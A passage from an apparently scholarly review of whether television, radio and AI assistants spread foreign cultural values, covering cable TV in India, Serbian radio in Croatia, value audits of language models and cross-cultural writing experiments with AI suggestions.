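Experiments remove self-selection because researchers choose at random who watches or listens. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, collected 77 experiments with films, television series and radio dramas. In the 63 that compared people given a story with people given no message or an unrelated one, the story moved people toward its message by 0.236 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person given the story would score higher than about 59 percent of the comparison group.

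Stories intended mainly as entertainment had about the same effect (0.241) as stories designed to teach something (0.233). This suggests that a programme can influence its audience without carrying a deliberate message, which matters for imported serials because exporters make them to sell and seldom to change anyone's beliefs.

The setting seems to matter more. The average effect was 0.322 in laboratories but 0.112 in field experiments, which come closer to ordinary viewing, and the margin of error for the field figure includes zero. People in a laboratory watch what the researcher gives them, while people at home leave the room, talk over the dialogue or change the channel. Effects averaged 0.268 immediately after exposure and 0.199 after a delay, so some of the effect lasted. But Rahmani and colleagues add that almost all the studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects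 found a decline.

These experiments show that stories can change people's minds. They provide weaker evidence about foreign stories, since researchers ran almost three quarters of the studies in the United States, often on health or prejudice. The meta-analysis also had no category for values. Its closest category, "priorities", covers how important people think a particular issue is. Only four studies measured it, and their combined result was inconclusive.

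### Cable television in rural India

Jensen and Oster (2007), in *The Power of TV*, used the spread of cable television in India as a natural experiment. Their data came from a survey of women in 180 communities, most of them rural, conducted each year from 2001 to 2003. Cable arrived in 21 of the communities during those years, usually because a local entrepreneur bought a satellite dish and charged neighbours for a connection. Jensen and Oster compared changes in these communities with changes in those whose access to cable stayed the same.

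After cable arrived, women named fewer situations in which a husband may beat his wife. They reported more say in household decisions, and fewer of them wanted their next child to be a boy. Birth rates fell and more girls were in school. The changes closed between 45 and 70 percent of the gap between rural and urban areas, and some were as large as the difference associated with five years of schooling. The average village had had cable for only six or seven months when the interviewers returned.

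The comparison follows the same women over time, so fixed differences between villages cannot explain the result. The result could still be misleading if villages got cable because they were growing richer or more modern. Jensen and Oster looked for signs of this and found that earlier changes in attitudes did not predict which villages would get cable next.

Probably only a minority of what these women watched was foreign. The most popular programmes on cable were Indian soap operas and game shows. One of the biggest hits, whose title means "Because a mother-in-law was once a daughter-in-law too", followed a rich industrial family in Mumbai. Jensen and Oster mention that many viewers could also get Western television, but the survey did not record which programmes people watched. The study is therefore mainly about city life reaching villages in the same country. It offers evidence on whether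 media from another social world can change attitudes, but only indirect evidence on media from another nation.

Even the values that the Indian programmes promoted are uncertain. Jensen and Oster stress that women in the serials often had jobs, money and few children. But Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2014), in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, point out that many Indian soap operas promote conservative and traditional values.

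Four years later, Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018) published a fuller replication, *All You Need is Cable TV?* They reproduced most of the results using the original data and code, then compared women by education. Cable reduced by 0.32 the number of situations, out of six, in which women with some schooling accepted beating. For women with no schooling, who made up 53.8 percent of the women in the rural sample, the reduction was 0.06, which is almost nothing.

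Lack of access does not fully explain this. In places with cable, 83 percent of uneducated women whose household owned a set watched at least once a week. Perhaps they watched different programmes, understood them differently, or had less power to act on what they saw. The survey cannot distinguish these possibilities. A few recorded conversations like those about *Dallas* would have helped.

In their replication, Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found a fault in the measure of attitudes to beating. One question was supposed to be about a wife whose family had not paid expected money or jewellery. Because a suspected dowry murder was in the news, the interviewers had instead asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, cable's average effect shrank from 0.16 to 0.11 situations and was only marginally significant. When they counted only women who rejected beating in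 every situation, cable made no difference. Cable seems to have led some women to accept beating in fewer situations, without leading more women to reject it altogether.

Only 21 communities gained cable, so the study was unlikely to detect modest effects, and any significant result was more likely to be a false positive than one from a larger study. The finding on women's autonomy was more robust, although it too depended partly on which questions the measure included. The evidence still favours some change among educated women, but the claim that cable transformed attitudes across rural India within months is much less secure than it first appeared.

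### Serbian radio in Croatia

The radio study, *Cross-border media and nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2011), has a clearer foreign source. It examined how Serbian public radio affected Croats who could hear it in some villages across the border. Croats understand the language easily, and the broadcaster's official mission includes strengthening Serbian national identity. Serbs and Croats had fought a war from 1991 to 1995, and Serbian forces had occupied part of eastern Croatia. The radio signal was still reaching the villages more than a decade after the war.

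Researchers took a portable radio to the centre of 139 Croatian villages and found that 16 could receive at least one Serbian station. Hills, forests and distance affect reception, and the villages with a signal did not differ systematically from the others in the characteristics the researchers had measured. Comparing whole villages also avoids the main problem with comparing listeners, which is that people choose whether to listen to Serbian radio. They do not usually choose their village for its reception.

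In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties gained 2.6 percentage points more of the vote where Serbian radio was available, on a base of about 7 percent. Villages with Serbian radio reception were also more likely to have graffiti that insulted or threatened Serbs. As a check, DellaVigna and colleagues tested reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, and found no effect on voting.

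In a small street survey of nine Croatian villages, about three quarters of people in places that received Serbian radio said they listened at least sometimes. Listeners were more likely to enjoy Serbian music, and some of the popular singers of the old Yugoslavia were hard to hear in public in Croatia. Many apparently tuned in for the songs and heard the politics as well. Others may have wanted to know the Serbian side's arguments in order to answer them. In an ordinary survey of listeners, this self-selection could look like an effect of the radio.

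A laboratory experiment gave a similar result. Students in the region heard a short mix of news and music from a Croatian station, an independent Serbian station, or Serbian public radio. Both Serbian mixes made their attitudes to Serbs more negative, and the public station's mix had the stronger effect. Attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change. None of the news items mentioned the war, but one of the public station's songs was about a Serbian commander accused of war crimes in Croatia.

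This is backlash in that listeners turned against the people whose cause the broadcaster promotes. Whether they also turned against its values depends on how those values are described. Listeners moved away from the idea of Serbia's greatness, but they may have moved closer to the idea of putting one's own nation first. Votes and graffiti are not enough to determine which description is right. A similar ambiguity could arise with assistants. A user who reacts to an individualistic reply by insisting on a personal right to live traditionally has rejected part of the reply but may have accepted its individualism.

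The result is limited because it rests on few villages with reception, in a region with recent memories of occupation. The pattern in the 2011 election was much the same as in 2007, but there was no effect among the 139 villages in 2003. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the 2003 result to poorer data, since engineers were still repairing transmitters and many residents were still voting in refugee camps. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it directly.

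### Weak averages, strong local effects and backlash

An average can be small because nobody changes much, or because some people change and others do not. The Indian replication is an example of the second case. The reduction was 0.32 for 46% of the women and 0.06 for the other 54%, which gives a weighted average of about 0.18, close to the 0.16 reported for all women. A reader who saw only the average would think cable had a modest effect on everyone.

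An average effect shrinks further when people move in opposite directions. In the Croatian villages where Serbian radio was available, the moderate nationalist party lost votes and the extreme nationalists gained them. In some analyses, the Social Democrats, the party most neutral toward Serbia, also gained. An average nationalism score across all voters could have missed much of this. Meta-analyses of foreign television have the same problem when they combine audiences that warm to a source with audiences that resent it.

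A weak effect on individuals can also have large consequences. DellaVigna and colleagues calculate that Serbian radio changed the votes of only 3 to 4 percent of the people it reached who would not otherwise have voted for extreme nationalists. Yet the nationalists' vote share rose by more than a third, because so few people had supported them to begin with. The same arithmetic applies to any trait with a bell-shaped distribution. If everyone's score rises by 0.2 standard deviations, which counts as a small effect, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average rises from 2.3 to about 3.6 percent. That change may show up in election results, graffiti counts or police records even when it is barely visible in questionnaire results.

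Comparing heavy and light viewers in one place can also hide effects, because viewers talk to others about what they watch. Iversen and Palmer-Jones found that after cable arrived, women in households without a television also reported somewhat more autonomy. They may have watched at a neighbour's house or heard about the serials. If a programme changes what a whole village considers normal, heavy and light viewers there will change together, and comparing them will show little. Comparing villages can capture the change, but it can also capture the effects of anything else that reached the village at the same time.

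The effects also seem to depend on how much the medium adds to what people already know. Jensen and Oster found the largest changes where attitudes to women had been worst, and where life shown on cable therefore differed most from village life. Serbian radio tended to have less effect in villages that had played a larger part in the war or had more war-disabled residents, perhaps because people there needed no reminder of the war. Both patterns come from small samples, but they fit the first link in the chain of absorption.

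The designs answer different parts of the question, and none answers all of it:

| Design | Deals with self-selection | Shows what people made of the content | Follows change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded group discussions | No | Yes, in detail | No |
| Surveys of heavy and light viewers | No, unless they measure the right background factors | Rarely | Rarely |
| Randomized experiments | Yes | Sometimes | Usually for hours or weeks, occasionally for a year or more |
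| Arrival of cable in some villages | Mostly, if no other change came with it | No | For a year or two |
| Accidents of radio reception | Mostly, if reception is unrelated to earlier opinions | No | Across elections, but not person by person |

Even the repeated election results from Croatia do not show that anyone's values changed for good, because Serbian radio was still on the air in 2011. Listeners may have become nationalists permanently, or the broadcasts may have kept renewing an anger that would otherwise have faded. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know how the same people voted after the signal stopped.

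## Audits of whose values the assistants express

Researchers who study television have to infer a programme's values by interpreting it, but those who study an assistant can question it directly, hundreds of times, in any language and with small changes of wording. This makes the first link in the chain of absorption much easier to test than the other three.

Tao and colleagues compared GPT models' answers to survey questions with those of 107 countries. Other auditors give models the kinds of dilemmas users bring, and people, or more often another model, must score the replies before auditors can compare them with survey data. Both methods measure the model's output skew, which is the way its answers lean. Auditors can mistake a fault in the questions, the scoring or the survey data for a value the model expresses.

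### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

The audit closest to the accountant's situation is *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, which appeared in April 2026. Jeripity Venkata (2026), an independent researcher working alone, put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the one that nearly matches the accountant's, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents who need regular support. Others involve an arranged marriage, a husband who expects his wife to give up her career, and a manager's bad decision. Each ends with "What should I do?"

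The imagined users came from ten countries on five continents. For nine, Jeripity Venkata asked each question in the local language, in the local language with a sentence naming the country, and in English with that sentence. For American users, the questions were only in English, without naming the country. Putting ten dilemmas to three models this way produced 840 replies. The paper counts seven languages but lists translations into eight besides English.

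Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) through 3 (balanced) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings. The World Values Survey supplied an "anchor" for each country and dilemma, rescaled to run from 1 to 5 as well. Then

gap = rating of the reply − survey anchor,

so a positive gap is supposed to mean advice more individualist than local opinion. The mean gap was +0.76. Jeripity Venkata reports +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan, the only country with a negative gap.

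Averaging the ratings and anchors in the paper's tables gives these figures and some that the paper does not discuss. Differences of 0.01 come from rounding.

| Users' country | Average rating of replies | Average survey anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
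| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The paper names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. The American gap is not far below the average. On this measure the assistants are more individualist than Americans too, which counts against the idea that they simply pass on American values.

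In the table, replies to Nigerian and Japanese users got similar ratings, 3.91 and 3.68, while the survey anchors are about two points apart. The anchors therefore account for roughly 90 percent of the difference between the two countries' gaps. The advice to Japanese users was on the individualist side of the scale, although Jeripity Venkata takes Japan's negative gap as a sign that the models have learned an outdated stereotype of a group-minded country.

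### A fault in the survey anchors

Because the results depend so heavily on the anchors, it matters what the anchors measure. Jeripity Venkata used five survey items as anchors, and the labels on four of them suggest a different question from the one respondents answered.

| Item | Label in the audit | What the survey asks | Dilemmas that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Parents' choice of degree, manager, doctor |
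| Q75 | Gender | Confidence in universities | Wife's career |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | Eldest child abroad, reporting a relative |

The IHSN Survey Catalog lists Q75 as confidence in universities. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) gives the wording of Q71, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) that of Q45, and *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) that of Q31. So the audit compares advice about an eldest child's duty to ageing parents with Nigerian opinion on male executives. The survey has a direct question about adult children's duty to care for their parents, which would have been a much better comparison.

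The rescaling is also doubtful. China's anchor on Q71 is 1.00, which the paper explains as a national average at the end of the response scale. That would require every Chinese respondent to have expressed "a great deal" of confidence in the government. More probably, the rescaling ran from the lowest country to the highest. An anchor would then give a country's position relative to other countries, and subtracting it from the rating of a text would not measure the distance between them. The +0.76 can't support the claim that the advice is three quarters of a point more individualist than local opinion.

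The ratings themselves don't depend on the anchors, and they suggest a lean. Every country in the table averages above the midpoint of 3, though India is only just above it. DeepSeek-V3 also rated how strongly the replies favoured personal autonomy, giving an average of about 4.6 out of 5.

But the askers in several dilemmas have nearly made up their minds. The student hates the degree "deeply", and the wife says she does not want to give up her career, so an aunt in Lagos might well take their side. To distinguish a cultural lean from ordinary sympathy, researchers would have to ask people in each country for advice on the same ten dilemmas.

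The judges are another weak point. Their ratings correlated at 0.575, so they shared only about a third of their variation, and no human rater checked them. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that both may share the individualist lean of the models they rated. The instructions also told them which country the user came from, which could have influenced the ratings. The "local language" version for Nigeria provides an accidental check, because it was in plain English and its prompts were identical to the American ones. Replies to those prompts scored 4.17 when the judges were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the user was American, so in this case the country's name made little difference.

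### Asking in one's own language

Naming the country changed the advice more than translating the question did. Scores for replies to the Nigerian prompts fell from 4.17 to about 3.78 when the user added "I am from Nigeria". When both the English and local-language prompts named the country, the effect of language depended on the model. Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no clear difference.

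If these effects are real, an Indian user who switches from English to Hindi gets slightly more family-minded advice from Claude and slightly less from Gemini. Writing in their own language would then be an unreliable way for users to get advice that fits their culture. But the effects may not be real, because Google Translate produced the prompts, and across three tests, chance alone would produce at least one result as strong as Gemini's about one time in ten.

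MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes a study that found a more consistent effect. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang gave ChatGPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, a large set of established psychological measures, and collected 100 answers in Chinese and 100 in English for each. In Chinese, both models' answers were more interdependent, giving more weight to harmony and ties with other people, and more holistic, explaining behaviour by circumstances more than by character. The difference held across measures and prompt formats. With Chinese prompts, the models were also more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your future".

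Lu, Song and Zhang compared each model's Chinese answers with its own English ones, so their study shows a shift in the expected direction but not how close those answers came to Chinese opinion. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured the distance from local opinion for 101 World Values Survey questions, seven languages and thirteen countries. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with local opinion) to 1 (the greatest possible distance), translating the questions moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 on average but left them 0.005 further from local opinion than its English answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also moved slightly further away, by 0.010 and 0.034, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash moved closer, by 0.012. Language changes the answers, but many of the changes are unrelated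 to what its speakers believe.

These four seem to be the newest models that anyone has compared with national survey data in detail, and developers have released others since.

### Chinese models and American answers

If the lean in models' answers came from the developers' own culture, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two questionnaires. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The second consisted of 19 items from the World Values Survey that ask how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are. Each model answered 20 times under each condition. The human answers came from about 500 people per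 country for the first questionnaire and more than 2,300 per country for the second.

To compare a model with a person, Haslett and colleagues used cosine similarity. They first standardized each set of ratings, for the same reason that researchers centre PVQ-RR scores, and then computed

similarity = Σ(model × person) ÷ (√Σmodel² × √Σperson²).

For standardized ratings, this similarity equals the correlation r. Suppose a model rates divorce 8, casual sex 5 and corporal punishment 2. Subtracting its average of 5 leaves 3, 0 and −3. A person who gives 6, 5 and 4 is left with 1, 0 and −1 after subtracting their own average. This is the same pattern in a milder form, so the similarity is 1. A person who gives 5, 3 and 4 is left with 1, −1 and 0, and the similarity is 0.5.

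All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Among the 15 that answered every World Values Survey item, similarity to American respondents was about 0.30 higher than similarity to Chinese respondents, and the difference was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model it was Chinese, brought the answers only slightly closer to those of Chinese respondents.

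A few topics account for much of the pattern. The models and the Americans rated the statements about care especially high, while the Chinese participants rated them average. The models and the Americans also found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. Haslett and colleagues suspect that the causes include the large share of English in training text and the standard training goal of harmlessness, which closely resembles the care dimension. Some Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. These explanations are speculative because the companies do not publish their training data.

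The finding is compatible with the language study, because a model can give more interdependent answers in Chinese than in English and still be closer to Americans in both languages. It also does not show that the models' answers are specifically American. Because the comparison included only two countries, a model whose answers most resembled Dutch opinion would probably still appear closer to Americans.

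*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) reports the one contrary result, scoring GPT-4 as strongly individualist (1.21) and a Chinese model as collectivist (−0.89). This result deserves little weight because each model answered each question only once and the paper is unclear about which Chinese model was tested. The abstract names ERNIE Bot, but the methods section says only that it was a leading model such as ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen.

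Politics is a separate matter because Chinese law regulates what models may say about it. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked recent Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions, and the results were mixed. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. A developer can make a model follow official positions on a few topics without changing its advice about families much, so audits of political answers and audits of family advice don't predict each other's results.

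### When the form of the question changes the answer

A model's answers may depend on how a researcher asks. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, had GPT-4o answer 72 two-option opinion questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. It answered in three forms: choosing an option, reasoning before choosing, and writing something open-ended such as an editorial or a social media post. The researchers scored how closely the spread of answers matched each country's survey results.

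The format made a modest difference. The American score was 0.66 for plain choices, 0.71 with reasoning and 0.70 for open-ended writing, and the margins of error overlap. The format had a larger effect on how often GPT-4o took a side. Between 29 and 40 percent of the open-ended answers fitted neither option, compared with under 2 percent of the plain choices. A survey format therefore elicits opinions that the model would often have avoided giving. In every format, the match was worst for India and next worst for China, while Japan tied with the United States.

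Other changes in how questions are asked have larger effects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also re-examined a report that GPT-4o values the lives of some nationalities above others. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison, so this reported bias came from the lack of a neutral answer.

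In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten World Values Survey questions in three tones, with ten phrasings each. They placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by how far they favour self-expression over survival values and secular over traditional values. Changing the tone alone moved one model by 2.4 map units, as far as the distance between some countries. When asked about homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first in 25 of 29 rewordings.

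All ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were in its self-expression half, including four Chinese models. An Arabic-focused model could not be placed because it refused to answer the question on national pride.

Nguyen and Ahmad summarize the instability as a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models.

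The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent. A high ratio means that an audit can't reliably tell one model from another. The models could still share a real lean, because the denominator measures only how much they differ from one another. If every model leaned the same way by nearly the same amount, the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large, however strong the lean.

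Rankings of models may hold up better in other tests. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty American, Chinese, Russian and other models on 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices. One choice was either more secular or more "emancipative", meaning that it gave more weight to equality and personal choice. On average, the models picked that choice 80 percent of the time when judging what someone else had done, 67 percent when advising, and 57 percent when acting on the user's behalf. The broad ranking stayed much the same across roles, topics, languages and randomness settings, though models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places.

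This does not settle which models lean most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role and GPT-5 was in the bottom quarter for emancipative choices, but the April audit found little difference between the same Claude model and GPT-5.4. The more secular or emancipative option was listed second in about nine out of ten of the scenarios where its position was identifiable, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more liberal than it is. No people answered the scenarios, so the scores cannot show whose values the models' choices resemble.

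The direction of the lean is better established than its size. The same lean appears in survey answers, moral ratings and, with the reservations above, advice. But Nguyen and Ahmad tested only in English, and consistent results across wordings of one survey don't show that the lean persists across tasks. On STONIC, a benchmark cited by Didenko and colleagues, there was a median correlation of 0.04 between models' answers to a values questionnaire and what the same models wrote when completing everyday situations. Someone who wants to know what an assistant will advise should study its advice, preferably on many more than ten invented problems. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) begins to do this with 600 questions from a public forum on interpersonal problems, tested in 13 languages.

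### Whether a national average is a fair standard

Most of these audits judge a model by how closely its answers match a country's survey results. Wedgwood and colleagues compared one answer per question with the whole spread of answers in a country. Part of any gap measured this way reflects disagreement among the country's own people. If 62 percent of people say yes and 38 percent say no, a model that answers yes still has a gap of 0.38, the smallest any single answer can achieve.

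That disagreement is considerable. On the moral questionnaire, Haslett and colleagues found that the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to those of individual Chinese participants. Survey data also become dated. Most audits use the 2017 to 2022 wave, and *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) describes the whole field as facing doubts about how timely and representative such data are.

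A more basic objection is that good advice can differ from the average opinion. Even if most Nigerians agree that the eldest child should stay, a good adviser wouldn't necessarily tell this accountant to stay, and she might be asking because she disagrees with most people around her. An assistant that matched the national average would give her the majority's view in the name of cultural respect. *Whose Norms?* (2026) separates cultural expectations from personal preferences by telling a model both and making it choose between them. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether closer alignment with a country's answers is desirable.

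For the narrower question of absorption, the national average only has to approximate what users already value, not represent an ideal, because users can absorb only values that differ from their own. It is probably a poor approximation too. People who bring their dilemmas to an AI assistant are likely to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, so their values may already be closer to those the assistant expresses. Suppose, using invented figures on a common scale, that the assistant's advice scores 3.9, the country 2.0 and the country's users 3.0. The gap between the advice and the national average would be 1.9, more than twice the gap of 0.9 between the advice and the users. An auditor could avoid this error by surveying users themselves.

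Such an audit would still test only the first link. The April audit analysed 840 replies to invented users, so it doesn't show whether real users ask such questions, change their minds after reading the answers, or keep their new views. Zhang warns that people in countries like Singapore and Malaysia who use AI in English "may unknowingly internalize these values". This is a prediction about the third and fourth links, since the study questioned only ChatGPT and ERNIE and no human users.

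## Experiments with users from more than one culture

The most direct way to test Zhang's warning about users in Singapore and Malaysia is to have people from at least two cultures use the same assistant. An experiment in one country can show that an assistant changes how people write or think, but not whether this happens because the assistant is foreign. If Indians start to sound like an American assistant, for example, Americans who use it may do the same. But if the Indians' writing changes more than the Americans' does, and becomes more like the way Americans wrote before using the assistant, this would suggest that the assistant's origin matters.

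Such experiments are few. Most of them study writing, and they are usually over in a single sitting.

### Indian and American writers get the same suggestions

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite celebrity or public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. They based the topics on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's model of culture as an onion, with visible things such as food on the outside and values at the core. The email was meant to bring out those values.

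The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and another 24 Indians and 29 Americans to write alone. The suggestions, of up to ten words, appeared in grey as people typed, and they could press Tab to accept them. Nobody had instructed the model to favour Western topics, but its first food suggestion to the Indians was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. In the researchers' earlier tests, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text contained something Indian.

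The Indians used the suggestions more. They accepted 25 percent of the suggestions in an average text, compared with 19 percent for the Americans, and about 53 percent of their finished text came from the model, compared with 42 percent. Suggestions cut the average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds for the Indians, or about 35 percent, and from 232 to 161 seconds for the Americans, or about 30 percent. The difference between these two cuts could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Americans benefited more, because the Indians had to accept more suggestions to save a similar amount of time.

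To compare styles, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar content and wording. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, the measure Haslett and colleagues used for moral ratings. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). But texts by people from the same country also became more alike (d = 0.26 among Indians and 0.33 among Americans), so some of the convergence came from both groups writing more like GPT-4o.

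Greater similarity between two groups doesn't show which one moved toward the other, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who did not. The suggestions brought Indian texts closer to the way Americans wrote unaided (d = 0.22). They also brought American texts closer to unaided Indian writing, but by about half as much (d = 0.12). This difference is the main evidence that the suggestions moved writing toward American style in particular. The evidence is modest, because both effects are small and the researchers did not statistically test the difference between them. The individual results also look more certain than they are, because the tests used thousands of pairs of texts and each text appears in dozens of those pairs.

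A second check, which is easier to interpret, used a simple statistical model trained to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. The model was right 90.6 percent of the time for unaided texts and 83.5 percent for texts written with suggestions. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, not much better than the 55 percent it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". The emails don't mention things like biryani or Thanksgiving that would identify the writer's culture, so the drop must come mostly from phrasing. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain it, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups. One change the researchers could identify was in vocabulary. Without suggestions, the Indians repeated words more than the Americans did, and with suggestions this difference disappeared.

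The loss of cultural detail is clearest in the texts about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. One Indian participant who wrote without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps, worshipping cows, and eating sweets for at least four days. Another, who had suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but filled out the text with "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", new clothes, and an exchange of gifts, much of which could also describe Christmas. Because two different people wrote these texts, they illustrate a difference between the groups but cannot show what the second writer would have written alone.

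### Did the Indian writers resist?

Agarwal and colleagues also found a sign of resistance. The Indians edited or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 percent of their texts, compared with 59.4 percent for the Americans. The researchers infer that the suggestions suited the Indians less well.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers drew 100 random samples from the texts, calculated both percentages for each, and ran a significance test that treated each sample as a new observation. With enough samples, any difference would pass that test. If the 144 Indian and 116 American texts are the observations, the gap of 4 points has a standard error of about 6, and chance would produce a gap that large about half the time. The Indian participants had also accepted more suggestions, so they had more to edit.

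*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment for 73 Indians and 76 Americans. Indians again relied on GPT-4o more, and by a wider margin, with 44 percent of their text coming from the model against 18 percent for the Americans. Indians modified about 8 percent of the suggestions and Americans 6 percent, so the earlier difference in how often they modified suggestions did not clearly recur. Everyone in this experiment had suggestions, so it could not repeat the comparison with unaided writing. The evidence for a shift toward American style still comes from the original 118 people.

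Better evidence of resistance comes from what people chose to write about. In the original experiment, the first celebrity GPT-4o suggested to each Indian was nearly always Western, and no Indian ended up writing about that celebrity. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions and 5 of the 36 who had them, almost the same share. A smaller share chose an Indian public figure with suggestions (16 of 36) than without (13 of 24), but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. Sushi appeared in three texts written with suggestions and in none written without them.

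Most of the Indian participants seem to have kept their own topics but accepted the model's phrasing. The accountant in Lagos might do the same, writing to her brother about their father's illness as she had intended, but in sentences that sound like a Toronto care agency's.

A person can describe Diwali blandly and remain just as devout, so a change in phrasing doesn't show a change in values. After the writing tasks, Agarwal and colleagues gave everyone a short questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, and Indians and Americans differed on eight of its ten values. But the researchers used the answers only to confirm that the two nationalities differed. They report no comparison between Indians who had just written with suggestions and Indians who had written alone. Because participants were randomly assigned to those groups, the comparison would have been a fair test of whether the suggestions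 shifted anyone's value priorities for the moment, though a weak one, since groups of 24 and 36 can reliably reveal only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The researchers also didn't ask participants to write again later without the suggestions.

### Telling users what the assistant's values are

Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether people rely less on an assistant once they know it has values. They put 15 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4o and made a bar chart of its answers, such as how important it rated family, work and religion. About a quarter of the participants never saw the chart. The rest saw it at one of two points before they began writing, and one group saw their own answers beside the model's.

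In the group that saw the chart without first answering the questions, 24 percent of the text came from the model, compared with 36 percent in the group that never saw the chart. Their texts were also less alike, and more of them included personal details, such as a family cornbread recipe. The other two groups also relied on the model less, but not by enough to rule out chance. The researchers had expected that showing people how their values differed from the model's would work best, but it brought no extra benefit.

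Among participants who saw any version of the chart, those whose own answers were further from the model's used less of its suggested text, especially when they differed on social questions. This is roughly what the active-audience view predicts. But the researchers found that most suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so participants had little to filter out. The chart may just have made them warier of the model or more eager to sound like themselves.

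### Direct and indirect emails in Japan and the United States

In the writing experiment, the Indian participants moved further toward American style, but they also accepted more of the assistant's text. Had they accepted as much from an Indian assistant, they might have moved just as far toward its style. Agarwal and colleagues recognize the problem but argue that greater reliance on AI is itself a cultural difference, and that adjusting for it would hide the harm. That is reasonable if the concern is lost variety in writing, but it leaves unclear whether the Indian participants moved further because the assistant was foreign or because they accepted more of its text.

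One way to separate them is to give people from both cultures drafts in both styles. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment (one whose hypotheses the researchers recorded beforehand) in which 86 Japanese and 89 American employees wrote three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first alone, and for the other two they could edit an AI draft, one direct and one indirect. The situations involved asking a favour, disagreeing, and refusing a task. In one, the writer needs last-minute leave for a friend's wedding. The indirect draft apologises at least five times and calls the request "selfish", while the direct draft says that missing the wedding is "truly not an option for me".

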